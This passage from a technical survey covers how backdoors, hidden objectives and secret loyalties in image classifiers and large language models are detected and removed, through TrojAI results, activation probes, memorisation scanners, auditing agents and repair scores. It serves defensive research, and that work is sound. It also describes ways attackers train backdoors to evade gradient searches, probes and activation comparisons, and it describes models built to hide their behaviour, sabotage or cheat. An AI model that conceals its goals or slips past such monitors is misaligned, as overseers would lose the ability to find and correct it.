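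Attackers can also adapt to the search. Inversion follows gradients, so it depends on how the model's output changes as an input gets closer to the trigger. An attack called GRASP changes how the output varies near the trigger, and it evaded gradient-based searches while the backdoor kept working. Researchers still use Neural Cleanse as a standard check on new attacks, as in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a paper on image-model backdoors that appear after fine-tuning.

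### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis avoids the search by looking for statistical traces of a backdoor in the parameters, without running the model on any input. One such trace has a simple explanation. In many classifiers, the last layer computes the score of class $c$ as

$$w_c\cdot h + b_c$$

where $h$ is a list of features that are never negative. A trigger that works on every picture has to give the target class the highest score whatever the other features are. Training tends to achieve this by making many of that class's weights positive, so the sum of the numbers in $w_c$ stands out from the sums for the other classes. A team at the University of California San Diego turned this into a detector that needs only one sum per class and a standard test for outliers.

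Most traces are less obvious, so researchers train a second model to recognise them. They collect many clean and backdoored models, describe each with a list of numbers, and train an ordinary classifier on the lists. For each layer, the list may include the smallest, largest and average weight, several measures of overall size, and singular values, which show how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. The method is fast. One team processed all the test models from a round on malware detectors in about ten minutes.

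Comparing individual weights across models is hard because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with their connections moves thousands of weights without changing the function the network computes. Sorting each layer's weights by size removes this problem but discards information about where each weight was. For digit classifiers trained from scratch, sorting raised a detector's ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. For one group of models fine-tuned from public networks, it lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.80, probably because their neurons were still in the public networks' order.

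A classifier of models can also use their outputs instead of their weights. In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020) fed the same specially designed images to every network and classified each network by its outputs.

All such classifiers need a collection of labelled models similar to the suspect. A buyer won't normally have one and would have to train the models, including the backdoored ones, while guessing what kind of backdoor to plant. In one experiment that Reese and colleagues describe, each tenfold increase in the number of training models raised accuracy by about 10%.

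### TrojAI's hidden tests

Most detection methods are first tested by the same researchers who made the backdoored models. IARPA's TrojAI programme gave these jobs to separate teams. Its test teams, led by the US standards agency NIST, made 19,264 models between 2020 and 2024, about half of them with backdoors. Research teams practised on some of these models and submitted their detectors as finished software, which NIST ran on hidden models without a network connection. NIST also held back a third set to check whether teams were tuning their detectors to their scores on the hidden models.

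The rounds started with traffic-sign classifiers and moved on to other kinds of model. Some triggers made an object detector overlook a zebra, a game-playing agent walk into lava that it normally avoided, or a malware detector pass a malicious file. The largest models were language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Later rounds provided fewer practice models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, which is closer to what a real buyer would have.

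A detector had to give each model a probability $p$ of having a backdoor. The first official measure was cross-entropy,

$$-\big[y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\big]$$

averaged over models, where $y$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. Answering 0.5 every time scores 0.69, and the early target was half of that. The measure punishes confident mistakes severely, since giving a clean model a probability of 0.999 costs 6.9. In August 2020 one entry ranked the models moderately well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.71, but its cross-entropy of 6.19 was about nine times as bad as guessing. The organisers later switched to ROC-AUC.

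The table gives the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in 14 of the rounds. A dash means they list none.

| Round | Models | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 0.91 | – |
| February 2021 | Image classifiers | 0.93 | – |
| March 2021 | Text sentiment classifiers | 0.95 | – |
| January 2022 | Three text tasks | 0.92 | 0.77 |
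| August 2022 | Object detectors | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classifiers | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| December 2022 | PDF malware detectors | – | 0.99 |
| February 2023 | Object detectors | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| July 2023 | Agents, fixed lava | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Agents, random lava | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| August 2023 | Question answering | – | 0.97 |
| November 2023 | Android malware detectors | 0.99 | 0.99 |
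| February 2024 | Network traffic classifiers | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| April 2024 | Language models | 1.00 | – |

These are strong results for a blind test, but a detector with a high ROC-AUC can still miss many backdoors. Suppose a detector's scores for clean and backdoored models follow two normal distributions of equal spread. With a ROC-AUC of 0.93, it would catch about 41% of the backdoored models if the buyer accepted false alarms on 1% of the clean ones, and about 67% if the buyer accepted them on 5%.

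### Whether inversion beat weight analysis

Reese and colleagues found that trigger inversion was clearly ahead in January 2022 and February 2023, but weight analysis was clearly ahead in September 2022. They call inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as models grew larger, which is a somewhat stronger claim than these results support.

The inversion column also counts the two lava rounds, although the winning team didn't reconstruct a trigger in either. It measured how strongly each part of an agent's view pushed it towards or away from an action. The sight of lava counted against walking forward in clean agents, but often didn't in backdoored ones. A classifier trained on these measurements then separated the two groups.

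The perfect score on language models comes from 12 hidden models. If half of them had backdoors, a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of being perfect, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the test was easy because the organisers had trained each backdoored model to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase, and a model that had memorised the phrase would complete it when given only the first word. They made subtler backdoors for later rounds. Despite the perfect score, the final report's summary says that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete.

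There is better evidence that weight analysis gets worse as models grow. A team from the International Computer Science Institute held the data set and the type of trigger fixed, and its detector's accuracy fell as the models got bigger. A backdoor requires large changes to individual weights in a small network, which has little spare capacity, but many tiny changes can add up to the same effect in a large one. The team warns that size wasn't the only difference, because larger models also yield longer lists of features, and a classifier needs more example models to learn from a longer list. Weight analysis did well on the image classifiers of September 2022, which included modern architectures. Those models were fine-tuned from public networks, which probably helped because it keeps the neurons in a comparable order.

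### Detectors that fitted the test

Reese and colleagues tested detectors from each of three successive image-classification rounds, all with the same task, on models from the other two. One team's detectors did well on the December 2020 models they were made for but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Some of another team's detectors also worked on the older models, but none worked well on the newer ones. That team's next set of detectors transferred better. Detectors often scored better on the practice models than on the hidden ones, a sign of overfitting. Hidden and reserve scores were similar, so teams were probably not exploiting repeated submissions.

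The finding that detectors transfer poorly between domains is based on how much new work teams had to do whenever the domain changed. Nobody could test transfer directly, for example by running an image detector on a language model, because each detector works only with the kind of model it was made for. Within a domain, at least one detector clearly transferred well: the one for lava-avoiding agents scored 0.99 in the first lava round and 0.98 in the second without any adjustment, even though the second round had randomly placed lava and a new trigger.

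Detectors with a good overall score can also do badly on particular types of trigger. For the January 2022 text round, the test teams examined 25 of the better detectors. These had an average ROC-AUC of 0.88, but gave the right answer on only 32% of models backdoored with one kind of phrase trigger. In a round on finding names in text, accuracy fell to 47% on models with a certain single-word trigger. ROC-AUC averages over the triggers the organisers included, but an attacker can pick the type that detectors miss most often.

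In the September 2022 round, detectors did markedly worse on backdoored models without a whole-image filter than on those with one. The design of Neural Cleanse would lead one to expect the opposite, because it searches for small patches and filters defeat that search. A likely reason for the result is that many successful detectors in that round didn't search for patches.

Other patterns changed from round to round. Backdoored models with lower accuracy were harder to detect in February 2021, but in September 2022 the more accurate ones were harder. Reese and colleagues point out that they had results on about 300 models for the earlier round, while the settings could be combined in some 900 million ways. Even a large test programme can therefore provide little evidence about combinations it didn't include.

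### When nobody planted the trigger

If the model in the ten-class example had no backdoor, and class 4 had an unremarkable mask of 58 pixels but class 6 happened to have one of 30 pixels, class 6 would score 2.2 and the test would flag a clean model. In practice, such false alarms can come from natural trojans, which models learn from ordinary data. For example, a patch of grass can work like a trigger for "cow" because most of the cows in the training set stood on grass. *Pick your Poison* shows another example, in which Neural Cleanse recovered a pattern that looked like an airplane for the class "airplane", which nobody had poisoned. The pattern worked almost every time.

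TrojAI's organisers tried to reduce the problem by training the models to high accuracy and making them resistant to adversarial examples, which removes many accidental shortcuts. Teams still had to add filters to their detectors. A buyer can't count on a supplier having trained a model so carefully.

One filter, Ex-Ray, compares a recovered trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes. Suppose a face-recognition model is trained to identify two people, Anna and Beth, who differ only in their noses. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest group of neurons whose activations, when swapped between pictures of Anna and Beth, also swap the model's predictions. Those neurons represent the nose. Ex-Ray then does the same with pictures of Anna with and without the recovered trigger. If the two groups largely overlap, the trigger is an imitation of Beth's nose, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural.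 If the trigger works through other neurons, it remains suspect. Adding Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and of another scanner by 17% to 41%.

Ex-Ray classifies triggers by how they work, not by whether somebody planted them. If an attacker chose a trigger that resembles a real feature of the target class, as in the experiment that added hats to photographs of cats, Ex-Ray might classify the planted backdoor as natural. It might also classify an accidental shortcut as planted, since a model can learn to rely on a watermark or camera artefact that has nothing to do with what the classes look like.

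For a buyer who only wants a safe model, it hardly matters whether a trojan was planted or arose naturally, since anyone who discovers a natural trojan can exploit it. (TrojAI added rounds on repair in 2024.) But accusing the supplier requires evidence that the trojan was planted, and a detector's output alone can't provide it, even if the recovered trigger works every time.

Testing the same pattern on other suppliers' models could help identify its cause. If it works on several that were trained independently on similar data, the cause is probably in the data and not in one supplier's training run. That would count in the supplier's favour, but it wouldn't rule out an attack, because someone may have poisoned public data that they all used.

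## Detecting backdoors in large language models

An image classifier has a short list of possible payloads, so Neural Cleanse could try them one at a time. A language model can output any text, and its trigger can be any text too. Many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens. The numbers of possible triggers with five and with eight tokens, two lengths that researchers have used in tests, are therefore at least

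$$32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4\times10^{22} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 32{,}000^8 \approx 1.1\times10^{36}$$

At a billion tests a second, the five-token search alone would take about a million years, and the tester would also need a way to recognise the payload when it appeared. The trigger may also be a condition rather than a particular string. The sleeper agents of 2024 reacted to the year, and other test models react to a topic, a mood or the user's employer, which people can express in countless ways. Reese and colleagues argue that older detection methods no longer work on large language models because there are too many possible inputs and because triggers can be abstract or conversational.

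The search can be easier than these numbers suggest, because many backdoors also respond to parts of their trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random fragments of a five-token trigger on three families of backdoored models. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, so trying every token in the model's vocabulary would have found it. But an attacker can train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

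### Reading the model's activations

A monitor can also look for signs inside the model that it is about to misbehave. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic did this with a linear probe, which is a single direction in the space of a model's activations. The researchers asked a sleeper agent whether it was a helpful AI and supplied the answer themselves, once as "no" and once as "yes". They recorded the activations $h$ at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted one from the other:

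$$d = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = d\cdot h(x)$$

The probe then scored new requests $x$ in the same way, with a high score meant to predict that the model would misbehave. The two example texts contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code, yet the probe separated coding requests that would produce insecure code from harmless requests with a ROC-AUC of 0.993, before the model had written anything. Probes built from similar questions did about as well, and the method also worked on the other sleeper agents, including those with a different payload.

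Because the method was so crude, the researchers also tried it on a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, where it found no difference between the same groups of requests. They then tried 1,000 random directions, most of which did badly, though the best scored 0.953. A defender could not have identified that direction without examples of the trigger, so it isn't a usable detector, but its score shows how strong the signal was. In some middle layers, the largest source of variation among coding requests was whether the model was about to write insecure code. The year made little difference to the probe's score on questions unrelated to code, so the probe was not just detecting the year.

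Anthropic warned that this strong signal might result from how it had planted the backdoors. A model trained on thousands of examples to switch between two kinds of behaviour may develop an unusually clear internal switch. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar signal in a backdoor with a different payload, a change of language. Internal features identified prompts containing the trigger almost perfectly, though switching off many of these features rarely stopped the payload. This is further evidence that planted backdoors can be detected from a model's internals, but it doesn't resolve Anthropic's concern because this backdoor was also deliberately planted.

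*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in situations where it concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. The deception did not depend on a planted trigger. Matsuoka points out that if an attacker knows about a probe and trains a backdoor against it, the backdoor may not show the same signal. Hughes, Xing and colleagues have built backdoored models whose activations on poisoned examples were trained to match those of clean models.

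A probe needs access to a model's activations while the model is running, and it can detect a backdoor only when a request contains the trigger. It is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting one before purchase. Anthropic did not report a false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold. If the scores followed two normal distributions of equal spread, a probe with a ROC-AUC of 0.993 would catch about 87% of the dangerous requests while raising false alarms on 1% of the others. A coding assistant with 10,000 requests a day would then produce about 100 false alarms daily.

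### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Someone inspecting a model before use doesn't have requests that contain the trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to do without them. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but gets no examples of the hidden one. The researchers then look for prompts on which the two models still differ, as measured by

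$$s(x)=\sum_{\text{layers } l}\big\lVert h_l^{\text{copy}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\rVert$$

or by a related measure that compares only the directions of the activations.

One backdoor made the model quote Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. The test set had 518 groups of ten prompts on many subjects, and none of the prompts was the exact trigger. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional world scored 2.7 standard deviations above it. An auditor who read the highest-scoring prompts would have had a good idea of where to look for the trigger.

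The method works because a trigger topic has related topics. A random string has none, so Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect to find such a trigger from ordinary prompts. They also wrote a few of the 518 groups to be close to the triggers, which made the test easier. When they checked a DeepSeek model for political censorship, no relevant group ranked in the top ten. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the method needs the suspect model's weights as well as a suitable clean model.

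Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the public model's. In one version, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, where an auditor who read only the top ten would miss it. They conclude that this method can't hide the backdoor without sacrificing it, but many attackers would accept a 48% success rate. The backdoor in this version was also triggered by 8% of inputs that should not have set it off, which might give it away in use.

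### Recovering the poison that a model has memorised

Language models memorise some of their training text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues, all at Microsoft, found that backdoored models are especially likely to repeat the poisoned examples. Their scanner uses this to shrink the search from all possible strings to a few that the model itself produces:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it chooses tokens. Some of the outputs will be near copies of examples from its fine-tuning data.
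2. Group similar outputs together and extract the pieces of text that keep recurring.
3. Cut these pieces into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, and score how much each one affects the model like a trigger. Keep the best ten.
4. Put each of the ten in front of ordinary questions and check whether the answers change in a suspicious way.

The score in the third step has three main parts:

$$L(c)=\gamma\,A(c)+\delta\,H(c)+\zeta\,D(c)$$

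and the scanner looks for the candidates $c$ with the lowest $L$. The first part, $A$, comes from attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each token should draw on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mostly on one another, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them, so $A$ is low. $H$ is the entropy of the output, which falls towards zero as the model becomes certain of its next token. A trigger with a fixed payload makes the model very certain. $D$ is based on the probability of the model's normal answer, which drops when the payload takes over. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each part.

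The team tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 whose payload was a fixed hostile phrase. It also found working triggers for five of the six that wrote insecure code, although one of those triggers looked nothing like the original. It missed backdoors when its second step failed to isolate the trigger or its third step ranked the trigger too low. It raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models.

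If the scanner's true false-alarm rate were 20%, it would still have had about a 5% chance of passing all 13 clean models. The result is good evidence that the scanner doesn't flag most clean models, but 13 models are too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 10%.

The scanner needs only the model's files and no training, so a site that hosts models could run it. The team says it also requires no knowledge of the payload, which is true of the first three steps. But somebody had to choose what to measure in the fourth step, which was either how uniform the answers became or how many security flaws the code contained. A payload that subtly changed the model's political advice might escape detection by both measures.

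The scanner's success also depends on how the attacker inserted the backdoor. The team planted its backdoors by fine-tuning, and fine-tuning examples begin with the same marker that the scanner uses as its prompt. Poison in ordinary web prose, like Hu and colleagues' stated rules, does not begin with that marker and may be much harder to extract. An edit like Lazarus might leave no poisoned examples to recover, since the attacker writes the mechanism into a few neurons. Even when Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on a backdoor they had fine-tuned themselves, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poison. They could strengthen this evidence with their own method, so the two may work better together.

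### When the defender knows the payload

Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what it is for. They give two reasons. First, every language model is full of things that work like backdoors. An instruction to answer in Spanish changes the output as reliably as any trigger, so a detector that looks for all such switches will find thousands of harmless ones. Second, a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears. Microsoft's results contradict this second claim, at least for fine-tuned backdoors, because the poisoned data leaked without anyone supplying the trigger. The first reason is stronger, and it explains why the scanner needs a measure of suspicious change.

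Knowing a backdoor's payload gave only limited help in finding its trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and searched for triggers that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests. When they tried thousands of single tokens, the planted trigger usually scored high, but so did many other tokens, because the fine-tuning, which used little compute, had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. Two gradient-based methods found working jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A third method, which searched for tokens that sharply disrupt the weights responsible for refusing, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

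As with natural trojans in image classifiers, an input that produces the target behaviour may not be the attacker's trigger. A careful buyer would be able to tell from the general weakness of these models that something was wrong, but an attacker with more time and better training methods would presumably avoid that weakness.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers that have a meaning, such as a date, when the payload was already known. They searched for a change to the model's activations that would produce the payload, then checked which concept the change resembled. This method recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

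### Audits for a hidden objective

An auditor can use all these tools together, along with plain conversation. In 2025 Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective, to exploit flaws in the way its answers were scored, and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* adds that the successful teams had the weights and the training data, while the team that failed could only send the model questions. The result fits the idea that access matters, but a single team's failure can't show how much. The exercise also couldn't measure false alarms, because no team was given a model without a hidden objective.

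Human audits are slow, and the same people can't repeat one once they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described AI agents that could uncover a planted goal. Sheshadri and colleagues then built a larger test for such agents, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained it not to confess. Many of these behaviours appear without a particular trigger, so the test covers more than backdoors.

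The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could question the target at length before making ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right. With conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models, but none did as well overall.

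The difficulty of auditing a model depended heavily on how the team had planted the behaviour. Models trained on documents that described the behaviour were the easiest to audit. The hardest were those trained on example conversations and then penalised for confessing, for which the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. Nobody knows which group is more like the models a real attacker would produce.

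One behaviour was close to a true backdoor. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Conversation alone rarely revealed this. But when a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users from Anthropic, and the auditor investigated further. The auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another. Microsoft's scanner relies on much the same weakness, since both methods get a model to reproduce the kind of input it was trained on.

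Auditors often failed to use good evidence. In one case a tool pointed directly to competitive programming problems, where the target model was cheating, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of their tools, so these success rates probably understate what the auditors available now can do.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the team had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The three models had not been trained to conceal the sabotage, so finding them was much easier than finding a backdoor.

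### False alarms among ten thousand models

The published tests support only weak conclusions about false alarms:

| Method | Access needed | False alarms | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probes | Activations, during a request with the trigger | Only ROC-AUC reported (0.993) | Equivalent to Claude 2, size undisclosed |
| Comparison with a clean copy | Weights and a clean model | Ranks prompts for any model, so no rate | About 9 billion parameters |
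| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | 0 of 13 clean models | 14 billion |
| *AuditBench* agents | Conversation; weights for some tools | Every model had a hidden behaviour, so no rate | 70 billion |
| Anthropic's release audit | Person with an auditing agent | 0 of 2 harmless models | Not stated |

A low false-alarm rate matters because most models are presumably clean. Suppose a site hosts 10,000 models, of which 10 have a backdoor. A detector catches 95% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. On average, the result would be:

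| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Clean | 499.5 | 9,490.5 | 9,990 |

Only 9.5 of the 509 flagged models, or fewer than 2%, would have a backdoor, so a supplier whose model was flagged would very likely be innocent.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1% for half of the flagged models to be backdoored. To show that a detector is that accurate, researchers would have to run it on about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. A second test with the same error rates could also help. If its errors were independent of the first test's, about 9 backdoored and 25 clean models would fail both. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because natural trojans could easily set off both detectors.

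The same detector is much more useful to a buyer. Among the models that pass, only about one in 19,000 has a backdoor, compared with one in 1,000 before the test. A company that can choose between several similar models loses little by rejecting a clean one. But this benefit depends on the detector catching 95% of the backdoors attackers actually use, and published detection rates come mostly from backdoors that researchers made without trying to evade the detector.

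### Secret loyalties

All the methods above look for some regular link between an input and a behaviour. A secret loyalty may have no such link. The attacker gives the model a goal, to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state, known as the principal. The model then works out for itself when to act and what to do. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* draws the line here: with a backdoor the attacker chooses the behaviour in advance, even if the trigger is a broad topic, whereas a loyal model chooses its own behaviour in each situation. It might give slightly worse advice to the principal's rivals one day and overlook a piece of evidence the next. (An attacker can also combine the two, with a password that switches the loyalty on.)

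Trigger inversion is poorly suited to detecting a loyal model, because no pattern reliably produces the same output. Microsoft's scanner would face the same difficulty, since it looks for recurring strings and a sudden loss of variety in the answers. A loyal model that judges the risk of discovery could also behave well whenever it suspected a test. Banerjee and Aarne thought that models at the time lacked the awareness and independence for such scheming, but that this could soon change.

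In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage users towards extreme acts, but only if the user already held extreme views and the act would benefit one particular politician. The models did this in about 70% of test conversations that met both conditions. They did it in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians, and in at most 2.5% of conversations about the chosen politician where the user did not already hold extreme views.

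The two researchers then tried five ways of questioning the models, without access to the weights, while varying what the auditor knew:

| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any model and method |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The above, and the condition that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| That secret loyalties exist, and who the principal is | 17% |

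Each rate comes from only 30 answers, so 17% is five answers. These tests raised no false alarms on the original Qwen models. When an automated auditor knew both the principal and the condition, it drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the loyal models. But the smallest original model also gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its conversations, so even with this knowledge the auditor couldn't cleanly separate the loyal models from the originals.

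These models fall well short of the schemers that Banerjee and Aarne worry about. They react to a fairly specific situation, much like a backdoor triggered by a topic, and nothing suggests that they plan. The loyalty was also less reliable in conversations unlike those in the training data, which made it less useful to an attacker but harder for an auditor to detect. Lamerton and Roger didn't test methods that read activations, but they think such methods might do better.

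### Whether a loyalty is easier to find

Loyalties could also be easier to detect than backdoors, because a trigger can be any string, while only a limited number of states, companies and individuals could plausibly corrupt a major model. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests testing for loyalty to each in turn. The 17% in the table gives this some support, since naming the principal was the only clue that helped. However, checking for a loyalty takes many conversations and a comparison with a clean model, whereas checking a string takes one run of the model. With 200 possible principals, 50 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, an auditor would need 200,000 conversations per model.

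Planting a loyalty also seems to take more data than planting a fixed trigger and payload. Lamerton and Roger's models needed about 60,000 training conversations for a loyalty, while a fixed trigger and payload reached 100% success in the 7-billion-parameter model after fewer than 900 examples. More poisoned data gives a filter more chances to detect it. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 samples. With 12.5% of the data poisoned, five of the seven samples it rated most worrying were poisoned. With 3.1%, it was one of three. At 0.1%, a random sample of 100 would usually contain no poison, so the monitor would have to read far more of the data.

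Phantom Transfer, an attack by Draganov and colleagues, weakens this argument further, because it made models fond of a country through data that even a well-informed filter did not flag. However, nobody has shown that innocent-looking data can teach a model the much more complex behaviour of judging risks and acting on someone's behalf.

A model that schemes has to weigh its opportunities even when it decides to do nothing, and this may leave signs in its written reasoning or its activations. A backdoor can keep a model's secret loyalty to a person or group dormant until someone supplies a password. The signs may not appear before then, so an auditor has much less to observe. An attacker with long-term plans would also want the loyalty to pass to later models, so the loyal model would have to influence their training data, code or weights. Developers can watch those few places closely, provided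 that the AI systems they use as monitors aren't loyal to the same person or group.

Testing for loyalty to one principal at a time also requires an auditor willing to consider every plausible principal. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the US agencies able to examine frontier models all belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign government, but little reason to look for loyalty to the executive. The foundation proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress and has enough access to do more than query the models.

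## Removing backdoors, and what can be proved about finding them

A developer who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor could treat it anyway, hoping to remove any backdoor without doing much damage. The treatment has to work when the trigger and payload are unknown, and it has to be safe for clean models.

### Pruning, retraining and cleaning the input

In pruning, the defender runs clean inputs through the model, finds the neurons that hardly respond, and deletes them by setting their weights to zero. This should remove a backdoor that uses neurons of its own, like those that Gu and colleagues found in their road-sign networks. An attacker can get around pruning by training the backdoor into neurons that the model also needs for ordinary inputs. A method called fine-pruning therefore adds a second step, in which the defender fine-tunes the pruned model on clean data. Pruning removes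 the neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, which fine-tuning would barely change, and fine-tuning can then change the active neurons that remain.

If trigger inversion has recovered a pattern that sets off the backdoor, the defender can add it to clean examples and fine-tune the model on them with their correct labels. The payload now raises the loss, so training weakens it. This helps against the attacker's own trigger only to the extent that the trigger and the recovered pattern work through the same neurons.

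Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI method called selective amnesia, which doesn't need a trigger. The defender fine-tunes the model on clean examples with random labels until it loses both its ordinary ability and the backdoor. Training on a small set of correctly labelled examples then restores the ordinary ability, and that set contains nothing that would reintroduce the backdoor.

Input cleaning changes the model's inputs and not the model itself. One TrojAI team slightly blurred each picture, because small trigger patches tend to have sharp edges that blurring weakens. Blurring would do little against a trigger that applies a colour filter to the whole picture, and it has no obvious equivalent for text.

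Standard methods for removing backdoors have worked poorly on newer models. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested several of them against six attacks on two models that take images and text. When one model captioned images, clean fine-tuning left the success rate above 83% for five of the six attacks. On the other model, it cut one attack's success rate to 0.2% but ruined the model, whose score on clean questions fell from 83.56 to 8.66. Two pruning methods left the success rate of every attack on the second model above 93%. The paper's own method, which removes only certain directions in the weights, worked in every setting tested, but so far only its inventors have reported results.

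A stranger approach is for the defender to plant more backdoors. Lin, Yu and colleagues report in *Backdoor Collapse* that when they planted known backdoors in a compromised model, the unknown one clustered with them in the model's activations. This gives the defender a way to target them together.

*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested a related defence on a backdoored retriever, the program that picks documents for an AI search agent. The defender planted a second backdoor and then trained the retriever to unlearn it. The second backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, but the original survived. It also survived fine-tuning on 27,500 clean examples, with or without first pruning 30% of the weights, and the trigger still lowered the agent's answer scores by 23 to 30 points. The two studies used different models and different versions of the defence, so their results don't directly contradict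 each other. But the removal of a known backdoor is poor evidence that an unknown one is gone.

### TrojAI's repair rounds

TrojAI measured repair with a score called fidelity, which rewards a treatment for stopping the attack and penalises it for damaging the model:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

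ASR is the attack success rate. A treatment that cuts it from 100% to 20% while accuracy falls from 90% to 81% scores $0.8\times0.9=0.72$. Clean models have no attack to stop, so their first factor is 1 and only lost accuracy lowers their score.

In the image round of June 2024, Reese and colleagues compared simple pruning with two versions of a method from the research institute SRI:

| Treatment | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy, backdoored models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
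|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting the activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

(The final report gives the last score as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. The other columns fit 0.94.)

These scores match a plain average over equal numbers of backdoored and clean models. On that basis, a team that left every model untouched would have scored 0.50, with 0 for each backdoored model and 1 for each clean one. Pruning therefore scored barely higher than doing nothing, because it stopped most of the attacks but roughly halved the accuracy of clean models.

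SRI's method did much better, but it leaves the backdoor in the model's weights and protects the model only while a second network is running. That network compares the model's activations on each new picture with those on 300 reference pictures, then either rejects the new picture or adjusts the activations. SRI trained it on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them with patch triggers, so its training data included many examples of the kind of attack it was meant to stop. In a separate test, the attack success rate rose from 17.8% to 29.0% when the reference pictures came from a different kind of data.

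Teams did far worse on language models. Here the organisers replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets about 25%. A copy of the leaderboard from December 2024 lists seven entries, including these:

| Entry | Attack success afterwards | MMLU | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fidelity | 66% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Second-highest fidelity | 59% | 52% | 0.51 |
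| Example entry | 76% | 59% | 0.45 |
| Lowest attack success | 41% | 25% | 0.30 |

The entry that stopped the most attacks also reduced the models' performance to chance. The top score is less impressive than it looks. The leaderboard's averages imply that about four in seven of the models had backdoors, so leaving every model untouched would have scored about 0.43. All seven scores are consistent with a starting attack success rate of roughly 80%, so the best treatment probably lowered it by only about 14 percentage points. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, and these results support that for language models.

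### Cutting a backdoor out of an adapter

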